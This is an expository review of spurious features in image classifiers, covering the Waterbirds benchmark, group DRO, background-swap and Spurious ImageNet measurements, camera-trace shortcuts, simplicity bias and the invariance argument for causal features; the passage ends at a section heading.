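# Spurious features in image classifiers and what it costs to discard them

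## What a spurious feature is and how its use is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". A learning algorithm fits the classifier's rules to a large set of labelled pictures, using anything in them that correlates with the labels. For cows, that can include the grass that is often nearby as well as the animal's outline. A classifier that relies on the grass can score very well on ordinary test photographs and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Researchers call the grass a spurious feature. They broadly agree that classifiers use such features, but disagree about whether to remove them.

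### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on this problem uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built from two photo collections in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The first collection contains photographs of birds, with masks marking which pixels belong to the bird. They labelled seabirds (albatross, gull, puffin) and waterfowl (mallard, grebe) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a scene from the second collection, using oceans and lakes as water backgrounds and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds.

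Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the waterbirds in the training set on water and 5% on land, and reversed these proportions for landbirds. A group is the set of images that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images in total and 56 in the smallest group. The other figures below are approximate and based on the 95/5 split.

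| Group | Training images | Share | Does the background give the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 3,490 | 73% | yes |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,060 | 22% | yes |
| Landbird on water | about 180 | 4% | no |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | no |

A classifier that ignored the bird and labeled an image "waterbird" if it contained water and "landbird" otherwise would be right 95% of the time on images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set. It would be wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, but its average accuracy would still be high because those two groups together make up only one image in twenty.

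Trained models can come close to that caricature. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, and trained it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst group was at 6.7%. The two models' averages differ by only 3.5 percentage points, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 53.3. The fully trained model classified every training image correctly in all four groups, so its weakness on the worst group could not be detected from its training accuracy.

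The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups contain enough images to measure. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the accuracy in each group by that group's share of the *training* set. "Average accuracy" on Waterbirds therefore means accuracy on data like the training data. A plain average over the test images would count the rare groups far more heavily.

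### Core features and spurious features

A core feature of an image, such as a puffin's bill, determines the label or belongs to the labelled object. A spurious feature, such as the water behind the puffin, correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation can change in other data. Here, "correlates" refers to any statistical association, linear or not.

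Spurious features are easy to identify in Waterbirds, where the experimenters chose the backgrounds themselves, and harder to identify in photographs that nobody assembled for the purpose. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) concede that a proper definition is difficult and instead distinguish three degrees. A bird feeder is a correlated feature for the class "hummingbird" because the two often appear together, though a feeder does not imply a hummingbird. They call the feeder spurious once a classifier learns to treat it as a sign of the class, and harmful if a picture of the feeder alone is enough to produce the answer "hummingbird", which happens with the models they tested. Spuriousness in this sense is a property of a model, whereas under the definition above it is a property of the data, so a dataset may contain a spurious feature that a particular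 model hardly uses.

Machine learning papers use the word "spurious" loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, classified 287 papers by their objection to spurious correlations. In 44% the objection is that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it. (A paper could fall into several categories.) Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition, which is the term's meaning in statistics. Bell and Wang also give an example of a correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense but still usable. The moon's phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, yet a model that predicts the tide from the moonlight might do reasonably well.

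### Three meanings of "causal"

Some papers use the term "causal feature" instead of "core feature". The term is less precise than it sounds, because "causal" has at least three meanings in this literature.

In the literal sense, a causal feature is one that causes the label. Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues use the term this way in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016), and they test for causes by asking what would disappear from a scene if something else were removed. Without a bridge, the car crossing it would not be there, so the bridge is a cause of the car's presence, and so is asphalt. Wheels and shadows, by contrast, are there because the car is, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues call such features anticausal.

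In a second usage, a feature is spurious if it is not part of the object, regardless of mechanism. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are "always a part of the object definition". Fingers are therefore not a core feature of the class "band aid", however often the two appear together. Singla and Feizi applied this definition to 232 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train many classifiers. For each class, they took the five features that mattered most to a trained network and asked crowd workers whether the highlighted region was the main object, a separate object or the background. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious.

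The third meaning is stability. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture and 90% of those from another do. The link between cows and green is strong in both, but it varies, and the variation is the warning sign. Each such body of data, gathered under one set of conditions, is an environment. Write $\Phi(X)$ for the features that a model extracts from an image $X$, and $Y$ for the label. The features are invariant if, for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ and every value $h$ that occurs in both,

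$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h].$$

The same features should support the same prediction wherever the picture comes from. Arjovsky and colleagues regard this invariance as the main sign that a relationship is causal.

A car's wheels show how much these meanings can differ. They are part of the object and appear in nearly every environment, so on the second and third meanings a classifier should use them. On the literal meaning, the wheels are an effect of the car and not a cause, while the road underneath, which most people would call background, is a cause. This depends on what "label" refers to, and *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) describes the two readings in use. If the label is the true class of the thing photographed, the class causes the features, but if it is the word an annotator typed after seeing the picture, the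 features, including the wheels, cause the label.

A feature that is part of the object can also change its relation to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues made a second widely used test set, Colored MNIST, from images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so that the shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time. They then added a colour, red or green, that agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment, so its relation to the label reverses at test time. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes the colour as lying on the digit's own pixels, which makes it part of the object.

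So different readers will take "use only causal features" to mean different things. This matters in practice. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) warns that a method suited to data with one causal structure may not perform well on data with another.

### Two accuracies

Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, searches for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training data. The loss $\ell$ on an image is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. A group that makes up 1% of the images, such as waterbirds on land, gets about 1% of the weight in this average. That does no harm as long as the model is used on the same mixture of images. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If a shift makes waterbirds on land common, the model's average loss will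 depend heavily on a group that had little influence on its training.

Hence the second measure. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. One can also train for it. In the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the algorithm minimises the loss of the worst group $g$ instead of the average loss:

$$\text{standard: } \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \qquad \text{group DRO: } \min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_g\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

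Someone has to label every training image with its group, which requires knowing the spurious feature in advance. After a search over training settings, standard training on Waterbirds reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% on the worst group, while group DRO reached 93.5% and 91.4%.

Those four numbers measure two kinds of accuracy, and a change in training can lower either one. On data like the training data, the group DRO model makes 6.5 errors per hundred images, compared with 3 for the standard model. On the worst group, the standard model makes about 36 errors per hundred, compared with fewer than 9 for the group DRO model. A claim that robustness lowers accuracy therefore means little unless it specifies which accuracy. Comparisons between a full model, which may use the spurious feature, and a core model, which has had it removed, need the same distinction. How much accuracy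 the core model loses on data like the training data depends partly on the spurious feature's unique information, which is the information about the label that the core features don't provide.

With a worst-group score above 90% already reached in 2019, Waterbirds is in a sense a solved problem. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Spawrious* that just balancing the two classes removes most of the difficulty. They generated a harder set of 152,064 dog pictures with misleading backgrounds, and on its hardest split no method they tried with a ResNet50 got above 70%. High scores on Waterbirds are also rather fragile. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) kept the same groups and changed only the mix of species inside the minority group. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most methods, and by about 34.7%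 for PDE, one of the best of them. A good worst-group score is therefore evidence about performance on the groups that were defined, with the mix of birds they contained at the time.

### Small perturbations, and a different kind of robustness

Classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, a weakness that can look similar. An adversarial example is an image altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The attack budget is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ2 norm measures the total size of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any one input value.

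The choice of norm matters because it determines which changes an attacker can make to an image. Singla and Feizi found features using a network trained against perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 3. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 input values. If these run from 0 to 1, an attacker within that limit could shift every value by about 0.008, which is two steps on the usual 255-step scale and hard to see. The attacker could instead change nine values all the way from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.008 would allow the first attack but not the second.

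Adversarial training is the usual defence. For each training image the algorithm looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\epsilon$ that raises the model's loss the most, and then adjusts the model to do better on the perturbed image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Group DRO's objective also contains a maximum, but it is taken over groups of unaltered images, while this one is taken over tiny changes to each image. These are two kinds of robustness. A model that is robust to broken correlations still recognises the gull when the lake behind it is replaced by a forest, while one that is robust to small perturbations keeps its answer when an attacker adds faint, calculated noise. Replacing a background that fills half the picture, with a typical change of 0.3 per value, is a perturbation of ℓ2 size about 80, far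 above the budget of 3 given earlier. Unlike the attacker's noise, the new background is also not chosen to defeat a particular model.

Researchers disagree about whether the two weaknesses share a cause. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, attribute both to reliance on spurious correlations, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues list adversarial perturbations as a separate failure. Non-robust features complicate the question because they need not be spurious. These features predict the label, but a very small change to the image can reverse their relation to it.

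### Three positions

There are three main views of what to do about spurious features. The first is that a classifier should use only causal features, because any other correlation may weaken or reverse where the model is deployed. The second is that it should use spurious features as long as they are predictive, since they carry real information and people rely on context too. The third is that a network can keep the features it has learned, but the weight each one has in the final prediction should change.

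## How far image classifiers rely on spurious features, and why they learn them

How much the choice between these positions matters depends on how heavily classifiers use spurious features in ordinary photographs. Waterbirds can't be used to measure this, because Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset to make the background a strong cue. Measuring it on ordinary photographs is difficult because nobody has recorded which parts of each picture are spurious, so researchers have edited photographs, searched for new ones that lack the object, or sorted the ones they already had.

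### Swapping the background

*Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a test set that groups ImageNet classes into nine broad categories and separates each object from its background. In the version called Mixed-Same, each object sits on a background from another picture of its own category. In Mixed-Rand the background comes from a category drawn at random, so it carries no information about the label. The background gap is the difference between the two accuracies:

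$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

The test compares Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same rather than with the original photographs, because cutting and pasting can itself lower accuracy. Both sets contain pasted objects, so that effect largely cancels. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which still uses the test, pairs the images so that the object's pixels, position and scale are the same in both.

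*Noise or Signal* reports the gap between accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand for five networks trained on ImageNet. The least accurate network fell from 69.7% to 56.1%, a gap of 13.6 points, and the most accurate fell from 85.4% to 77.6%, a gap of 7.8. Networks trained only on the nine categories generally had larger gaps, from 12.6 to 22.0 points. When only the background was left, they classified 41.5% to 45.7% of pictures correctly, compared with about 11% for guessing. Perhaps backgrounds are more useful in the coarser task, since a lawn helps to tell a dog from a fish but not one breed of dog from another.

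The models therefore keep most of their accuracy after the swap, and a background gap of 8 or 14 points is far smaller than the collapse on Waterbirds. Moayeri (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* by adding random noise to one region of a picture at a time. Noise on the object hurt performance more on average than noise on the background, although some highly accurate models showed the opposite pattern on particular images.

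### Spurious features class by class

A background swap gives one number for everything behind the object, so it cannot show, for example, that a classifier relies on the feeder to recognize hummingbirds. That requires identifying individual features, and Singla and Feizi's Salient ImageNet was an early attempt to do this on a large scale. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended it from 232 classes to all 1,000 in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. They examined five features per class and counted 4,370 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs as core and 630 as spurious. The spurious features were spread over 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five were spurious.

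Each feature comes with a heatmap of where it appears in an image. One test uses the heatmap as a mask to add noise to either the spurious or the core regions, then measures how far accuracy drops. A model that loses accuracy when noise is added to a spurious region was presumably using that region. Neuhaus and colleagues object that the two kinds of noise made no significant difference to performance, which leaves it unclear whether any of the features alone could make the classifier predict the class. More generally, adding noise produces images unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier may fail on them for that reason alone.

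Neuhaus and colleagues looked for spurious features without editing images. For each class, they split a network's score into components, each of which tends to respond to a particular subset of the training images. Starting from a plain grey picture, they then generated the image that raised each component the most. If the image showed a feeder but no bird, for example, and the network confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feeder was a candidate spurious feature. One researcher went through ten components per class in about 13 hours and a second checked the findings, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes. A spurious feature need not appear in most of a class's training images. The feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of it is visible in another 15%.

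They then built a dataset of real photographs, Spurious ImageNet, which covers 100 of these features with 75 images each. Every image shows the feature without the object. A classifier's score is its average AUC (area under the curve). For hummingbirds and feeders, the AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher hummingbird score to a genuine test image of a hummingbird than to an image of a feeder without one. A classifier that ignored the feeder should get close to 1, and random ordering would give 0.5. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network trained only on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, scored 0.803, so it ranked the wrong image higher in about one pair in five. Images were included only if they fooled at least two of four chosen classifiers, so the score is good for comparing models but is a poor guide to how often a classifier would be fooled in everyday use.

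These errors can also stay hidden in ordinary testing. A test set of labelled classes may contain no empty feeders, in which case a network's tendency to call them hummingbirds doesn't lower its measured accuracy. Accuracy does fall when the feature leads networks to confuse two classes that share it. For example, the networks classified photographs of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" was an available label.

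The third approach needs no new pictures. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, sorted the images within each class by how strongly the class's spurious features are present. Let $S(c)$ be the features annotated as spurious for class $c$, and $r_i(x)$ the strength of feature $i$ in image $x$, as measured by one reference network. With $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ as the mean and standard deviation of that strength over the class,

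$$\text{spuriosity}(x,c) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}.$$

Moayeri and colleagues ranked the validation images in each class by how strongly they show a spurious feature, such as water for otters. The spurious gap is the accuracy on the ten highest-ranked images of each class minus the accuracy on the ten lowest. All 89 models they tested did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 percentage points. Unlike ImageNet-9, the ranking does not hold everything except the spurious feature fixed, so some of the gap may have other causes. For example, an otter on land could also be in an unusual pose or partly hidden.

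In 15.7% of the classes the gap is negative. The most striking case is "car wheel", where accuracy is 54.2 points lower when the spurious feature, the body of a car, is prominent. The car body is a core feature of several other ImageNet classes, and the networks predict one of those classes instead. Many of these pictures contain both objects, so the drop is partly due to the labels. Of the spurious features that Moayeri and colleagues found, 63.8% are core features of some other class.

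### Data, training method and object size

Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a model's spurious features depend far more on the data than on how the model is trained. The variance of the spurious gap is 3.1 times larger across classes than across models, and classes with large gaps in one model tend to have large gaps in others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

Training method still makes a difference. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of the vision transformer, an architecture that cuts an image into 196 small patches. They removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence in the right answer fell. Then they divided the largest fall for any patch outside the box around the object by the largest fall for any patch inside it. On images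 that all three networks classified correctly, this ratio averaged 0.64 for the network trained with labels, 0.68 for one trained to reconstruct missing parts of pictures, and 0.35 for DINO, which learns without labels by matching different views of the same picture. On misclassified images, the three ratios were closer together, between 0.83 and 0.94.

The boxes are an imperfect guide to which features are spurious. The class "space bar" has one of the highest ratios, but the region outside its box is mostly the rest of the keyboard. In other images, the most influential patches covered a watermark, which is a clearer example of a spurious feature.

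Ratios were also higher when the object was small. Similarly, in *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) collected 15 ImageNet classes with especially strong spurious cues and found that their objects take up less of the picture and sit further from its centre. A small ping-pong ball gives the network far fewer pixels to use than the table and players do.

### Texture

Researchers have worried about texture as well as backgrounds. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They tested the networks on pictures whose shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and checked whether the answers matched the shape or the texture. The result became one of the best-known claims about how such networks recognise images.

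Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the claim that convolutional networks favour texture. When the cues in a picture conflict, the network's choice between them may not show how much it needs either cue when they agree. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and measured how well humans and networks still recognised the images. Convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, the form of small parts of an object. Newer architectures and training methods considerably reduced this dependence. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

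Even if the 2018 conclusion had held up, relying on texture would differ from relying on backgrounds. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so it is a core feature by the definition used here, although a network that classifies by skin alone may be brittle.

### Cues that people cannot see

Some spurious features are invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the marks that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. These marks reflect factors such as JPEG compression settings, resizing, camera make, aperture and exposure time. They correlate with content because people photograph different things in different ways. Among about 40 million captioned web images, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

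Stojnić and colleagues tested whether such correlations cause the reliance by creating some themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings, assigned one to each ImageNet class, and recompressed the training images. Each image had a chosen probability of getting its class's setting and otherwise got a random one. With the probability at zero, the trained network encoded almost nothing about JPEG settings. As the probability rose, accuracy rose on test images compressed with the same bias and eventually fell on the original test images. The network also became better at detecting resizing and camera make, which nobody had tied to the classes, so it had apparently learned to use fine pixel-level detail in general.

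The same mechanism can be much more damaging in medicine. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) used breast MRI scans from over 900 patients, made on machines with magnetic field strengths of 1.5 or 3 tesla. Scans from the two types of machine look the same to the eye. The researchers arranged the training and validation data so that every slice with a tumour came from one type of machine and every slice without a tumour came from the other. Two standard networks reached 99% accuracy on the validation data but only 52% and 55% on randomly chosen test patients, compared with 77% to 82% for networks trained on unbiased samples.

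In the biased training set, the machine always predicted the label, so the networks could fit the data without learning what a tumour looks like. The experiment shows how badly a perfect hidden correlation can mislead a network, but not how often this happens with ordinary hospital data. It also shows that validation accuracy cannot reveal the problem when the validation set has the same bias.

### Whether scale and data have reduced the reliance

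Most of the background measurements date from 2020 to 2022, and image models have grown a great deal since then. Scores on Spurious ImageNet allow a rough comparison of models by training data. ImageNet-21k is the larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes. LAION-2B contains about two billion captioned web images and is used here to train CLIP, a vision-language model that learns to match pictures with text. All the networks in the table had their final training on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes.

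| Network | First trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 1,000 classes only | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L, CLIP | LAION-2B | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| ViT-B | 1,000 classes only | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-L, CLIP | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |

Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-21k cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 20% to 9%. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest this is because bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus are separate classes in ImageNet-21k, so the network has to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. Pretraining on the far larger LAION-2B did no better. Some spurious features, such as the flag for "flagpole" and the storefront for "bookshop", stayed strong even after training on ImageNet-21k.

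The result is the opposite for camera and compression traces. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to these traces than networks trained on the standard classes. JPEG settings also correlate more strongly with labels in the larger dataset (0.067 against 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1). To check that vision-language training is affected too, they trained CLIP-style networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images that differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with the subject. The camera interfered more with recognition when the correlation was stronger. Of the published models they tested, CLIP and the similar SigLIP were among the more sensitive, and the DINO family was among the less sensitive.

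For backgrounds, the evidence on vision-language models is mixed. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP, used without any training on ImageNet labels, lost less accuracy on images lacking the spurious cue than its overall accuracy would predict. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) got a less encouraging result for a network that began as CLIP and was then trained further on ImageNet. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, shrank them, and pasted them either onto their own background, with the original object painted over, or onto a random one. The CLIP-based network was 5.8 points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on normal test images. But when the object was in the centre and filled a quarter of the picture, switching to a random background reduced its accuracy from 71.3% to 46.4%, and the ResNet-50's from 65.9% to 46.6%, which eliminated its advantage. When the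 object filled a sixteenth of the picture, both networks fell below 10%.

The two findings are compatible if further training on ImageNet makes models rely on its spurious features again, but the difference could also come from the architectures or from the pasted pictures, which are stranger than any in Moayeri and colleagues' test. None of these experiments included models that give text answers to questions about a picture.

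Scale has reduced some of the reliance on spurious features but has not removed it, and the reduction does not come from the number of images alone. A larger dataset helps when it breaks a correlation, for instance by labeling the feeder separately. Extra images that contain the same correlation, or a stronger one, only reinforce the network's use of the feature.

### Easier features come first

Standard training lowers the average error, so a network can learn any feature that helps lower it. This explains why a network might use both the bird and the water behind it to identify a waterbird, but not why it would come to depend on the water when the bird is more predictive.

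For SpurBreast, Won and colleagues also built biased datasets in which ethnicity, menopausal status or planned surgery, instead of the machine, matched the label exactly in training. Networks trained on these still reached 69% to 77% test accuracy, only somewhat below the unbiased networks. The datasets differ in size, so the comparison is not exact, but a perfect correlation appears to do great harm only when the property is easy to read from the image.

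Researchers call this preference for easy features simplicity bias. In their review of earlier experiments, Stojnić and colleagues report that networks rely on a simple spurious feature even when a more informative but harder-to-learn feature is available. Fatima and colleagues cite work by Murali and colleagues that connected poor generalisation to the easy features a network learns at the start of training. Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds fit this account. Worst-group accuracy was far lower after one pass through the data than at the end of training, as would happen if the network learned the background first and some features of the bird later.

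Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Stojnić and colleagues tested how well an image's JPEG setting could be predicted from each stage of a ResNet-50. The early stages captured this information in every network. It faded in the later stages of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept getting stronger in one trained on images whose JPEG settings correlated with their classes.

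### A proof for a small network

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that this happens in a simple case. Their inputs are not images but lists of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on the first two:

$$y = -x_1 x_2.$$

The label is $+1$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ and $-1$ when they agree. This rule, known as exclusive-or (XOR), is the core feature, and it always gives the correct label. The third number, $x_3$, is the spurious feature. It equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples (the majority group) and the opposite of the label in the remaining fraction $\lambda$ (the minority group). The other numbers are random noise.

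The core feature is harder to learn because neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts $y$ on its own. The averages of $y x_1$ and $y x_2$ are both zero, while the average of $y x_3$ is $1-2\lambda$, which is close to 1 when the minority is small.

The network has one hidden layer of $p$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x),$$

and its answer is the sign of $f(x)$. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly draws a batch of fresh examples and moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the loss. All weights start small, at a scale $\theta$. Let $w_{\text{sp}}$ be a neuron's weight on $x_3$, and $w_{\text{sig}}$ the part of its weights that points in the right direction for XOR.

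**The head start.** At first the network's output is near zero, and every example affects the weights about equally. A neuron's weight on $x_3$ soon takes the same sign as its output weight $a$. After that, per step,

$$\text{growth of } |w_{\text{sp}}| \approx \eta\,(|w_{\text{sp}}| + \theta), \qquad \text{growth of } \|w_{\text{sig}}\| \lesssim \eta\,\Big(\|w_{\text{sig}}\| + \frac{\theta \log^{C} d}{\sqrt{d}}\Big),$$

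where $C$ is a constant and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Both quantities grow in proportion to their own size, as money does at compound interest. But the constant term added at each step is smaller for the XOR part by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. When $d$ is large, the spurious weight is far ahead before the XOR weight has grown much at all, and the sign of $x_3$ already decides the network's answers.

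LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the XOR part doesn't catch up after the shortcut $x_3$ takes the lead. An example's influence on the weights depends on its margin, $\gamma = y f(x)$, which is positive when the answer is right and large when the network is also confident. The influence is proportional to $\psi(-\gamma)$, where $\psi(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, so it shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Once the network uses $x_3$ to classify the majority group correctly and confidently, those examples have almost no influence left, though they make up nearly all of the data and would also have taught the network XOR. Each minority example still has a strong influence against the shortcut, but there are too few of them to matter.

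The theorem covers a training run of about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, long enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR when there is no spurious feature. With the spurious feature, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as $d$ grows. The network does worse than guessing on the minority group because it relies entirely on $x_3$ there.

The proof needs large batches, small starting weights and a network of suitable width. Its most restrictive assumption is that $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, which means the minority group's share of the data approaches zero as the inputs get longer. Only the suppression depends on this assumption, not the head start. The theorem therefore does not cover datasets where that share is fixed, such as Waterbirds, where the background does not match the bird in about 5% of images.

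For that case LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation. The spurious weight stops growing when the average margin reaches

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

because at that point the few minority examples push back as hard as the many majority examples push forward. In the simplified version, which follows a single neuron, the XOR part then grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$ and eventually overtakes. The rate is about 0.28 when the minority share is 5% and 0.09 when it is 1%, so the smaller minority makes the network take roughly three times as long to learn the core feature.

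The simulations, with $d = 100$, broadly agree. When $\lambda$ is large enough, some neurons learn XOR later in training, and the network then classifies both groups correctly. Other neurons keep the spurious feature, and the two sets hardly overlap. Earlier experiments by other researchers also found that networks keep the spurious feature after learning the core one, in separate parts of the network, and that they take longer to learn the core feature when the spurious one is easier. Methods that keep a trained network's features but change their weights assume that the network has learned both kinds. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that this assumption had no theoretical justification. There is still no full proof for a fixed minority share.

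## The case for using causal features only

A network that has learned to recognize both the gull and the lake behind it will use both, because standard training keeps anything that lowers the average error. The first of the three positions is that training should stop the network from using the lake. This may reduce accuracy somewhat on data like the training data, but accuracy will no longer depend on how often gulls and lakes appear together, which developers can't control once the model is in use.

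### The worst-case argument

The argument began in statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) started from the fact that a causal model will in general predict as well as before if someone intervenes on the inputs or changes the whole environment, while a non-causal model can be badly wrong. They used this difference to search for causes. A researcher gathers data under several conditions and keeps every model whose accuracy is the same in all of them. With high probability, the causal model is among those kept.

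Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, applied the idea to prediction. The task is to predict a number $Y$ from features $X$ in an environment that supplied no training data. They make three assumptions about some subset $S$ of the features:

1. The distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in every training environment.
2. It is also the same in the new environment.
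3. The relation is linear, $Y = \alpha \cdot X_S + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X_S$ and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere.

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all environments that satisfy the second assumption. (There is also a technical condition on which values can occur.) The other features can relate to $Y$ in any way at all within $\mathcal{P}$. The theorem says that the predictor using only $S$ has the lowest worst-case squared error:

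$$\beta^{S} \in \arg\min_{\beta} \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - \beta \cdot X)^2\big].$$

The predictor $\alpha \cdot X_S$ has error $\sigma^2$ in every environment in $\mathcal{P}$. In one of those environments, all the other features are pure noise, and no predictor can have error below $\sigma^2$. Every other predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least $\sigma^2$. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also prove a version of this result that does not assume linearity.

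An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much the choice of features can matter. A core feature $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a spurious feature $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. When $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best predictor is about $0.09X_1 + 0.91X_2$, with a squared error of 0.9. The invariant predictor, which uses only $X_1$, has a squared error of 10, so it is far worse on ordinary data. But if $X_2$ is fixed at one million in a new environment, regardless of $Y$, the predictor that uses both features is off by about 900,000, while the invariant predictor's squared error is still 10.

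The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which nobody can test on training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues accept this but argue that no useful claim about an unseen environment is possible without such an assumption.

A critic might also ask why the worst case should matter more than the average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give a partial answer using a model in which the spurious feature is $Z = \gamma Y + \text{noise}$, with $\gamma$ drawn afresh for each environment. If $\gamma$ averages zero, the invariant predictor does at least as well on average as one trained on all the features. If its average is not zero, the invariant predictor is guaranteed to do better only if $\gamma$ varies enough between environments. When $\gamma$ stays close to some non-zero value, using all the features can be better. This may often be true of backgrounds in photographs, since waterbirds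 are usually on water in nearly every environment.

Using every stable feature is not always best, either. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) studies relations that are stable under interventions on the changing variables, which is a different condition from the first assumption above. In that setting, using all the stable features can lead to a higher worst-case error than using only some of them, so the proposed method estimates the worst-case error of each subset and picks the subset with the lowest.

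### From stable features to causes

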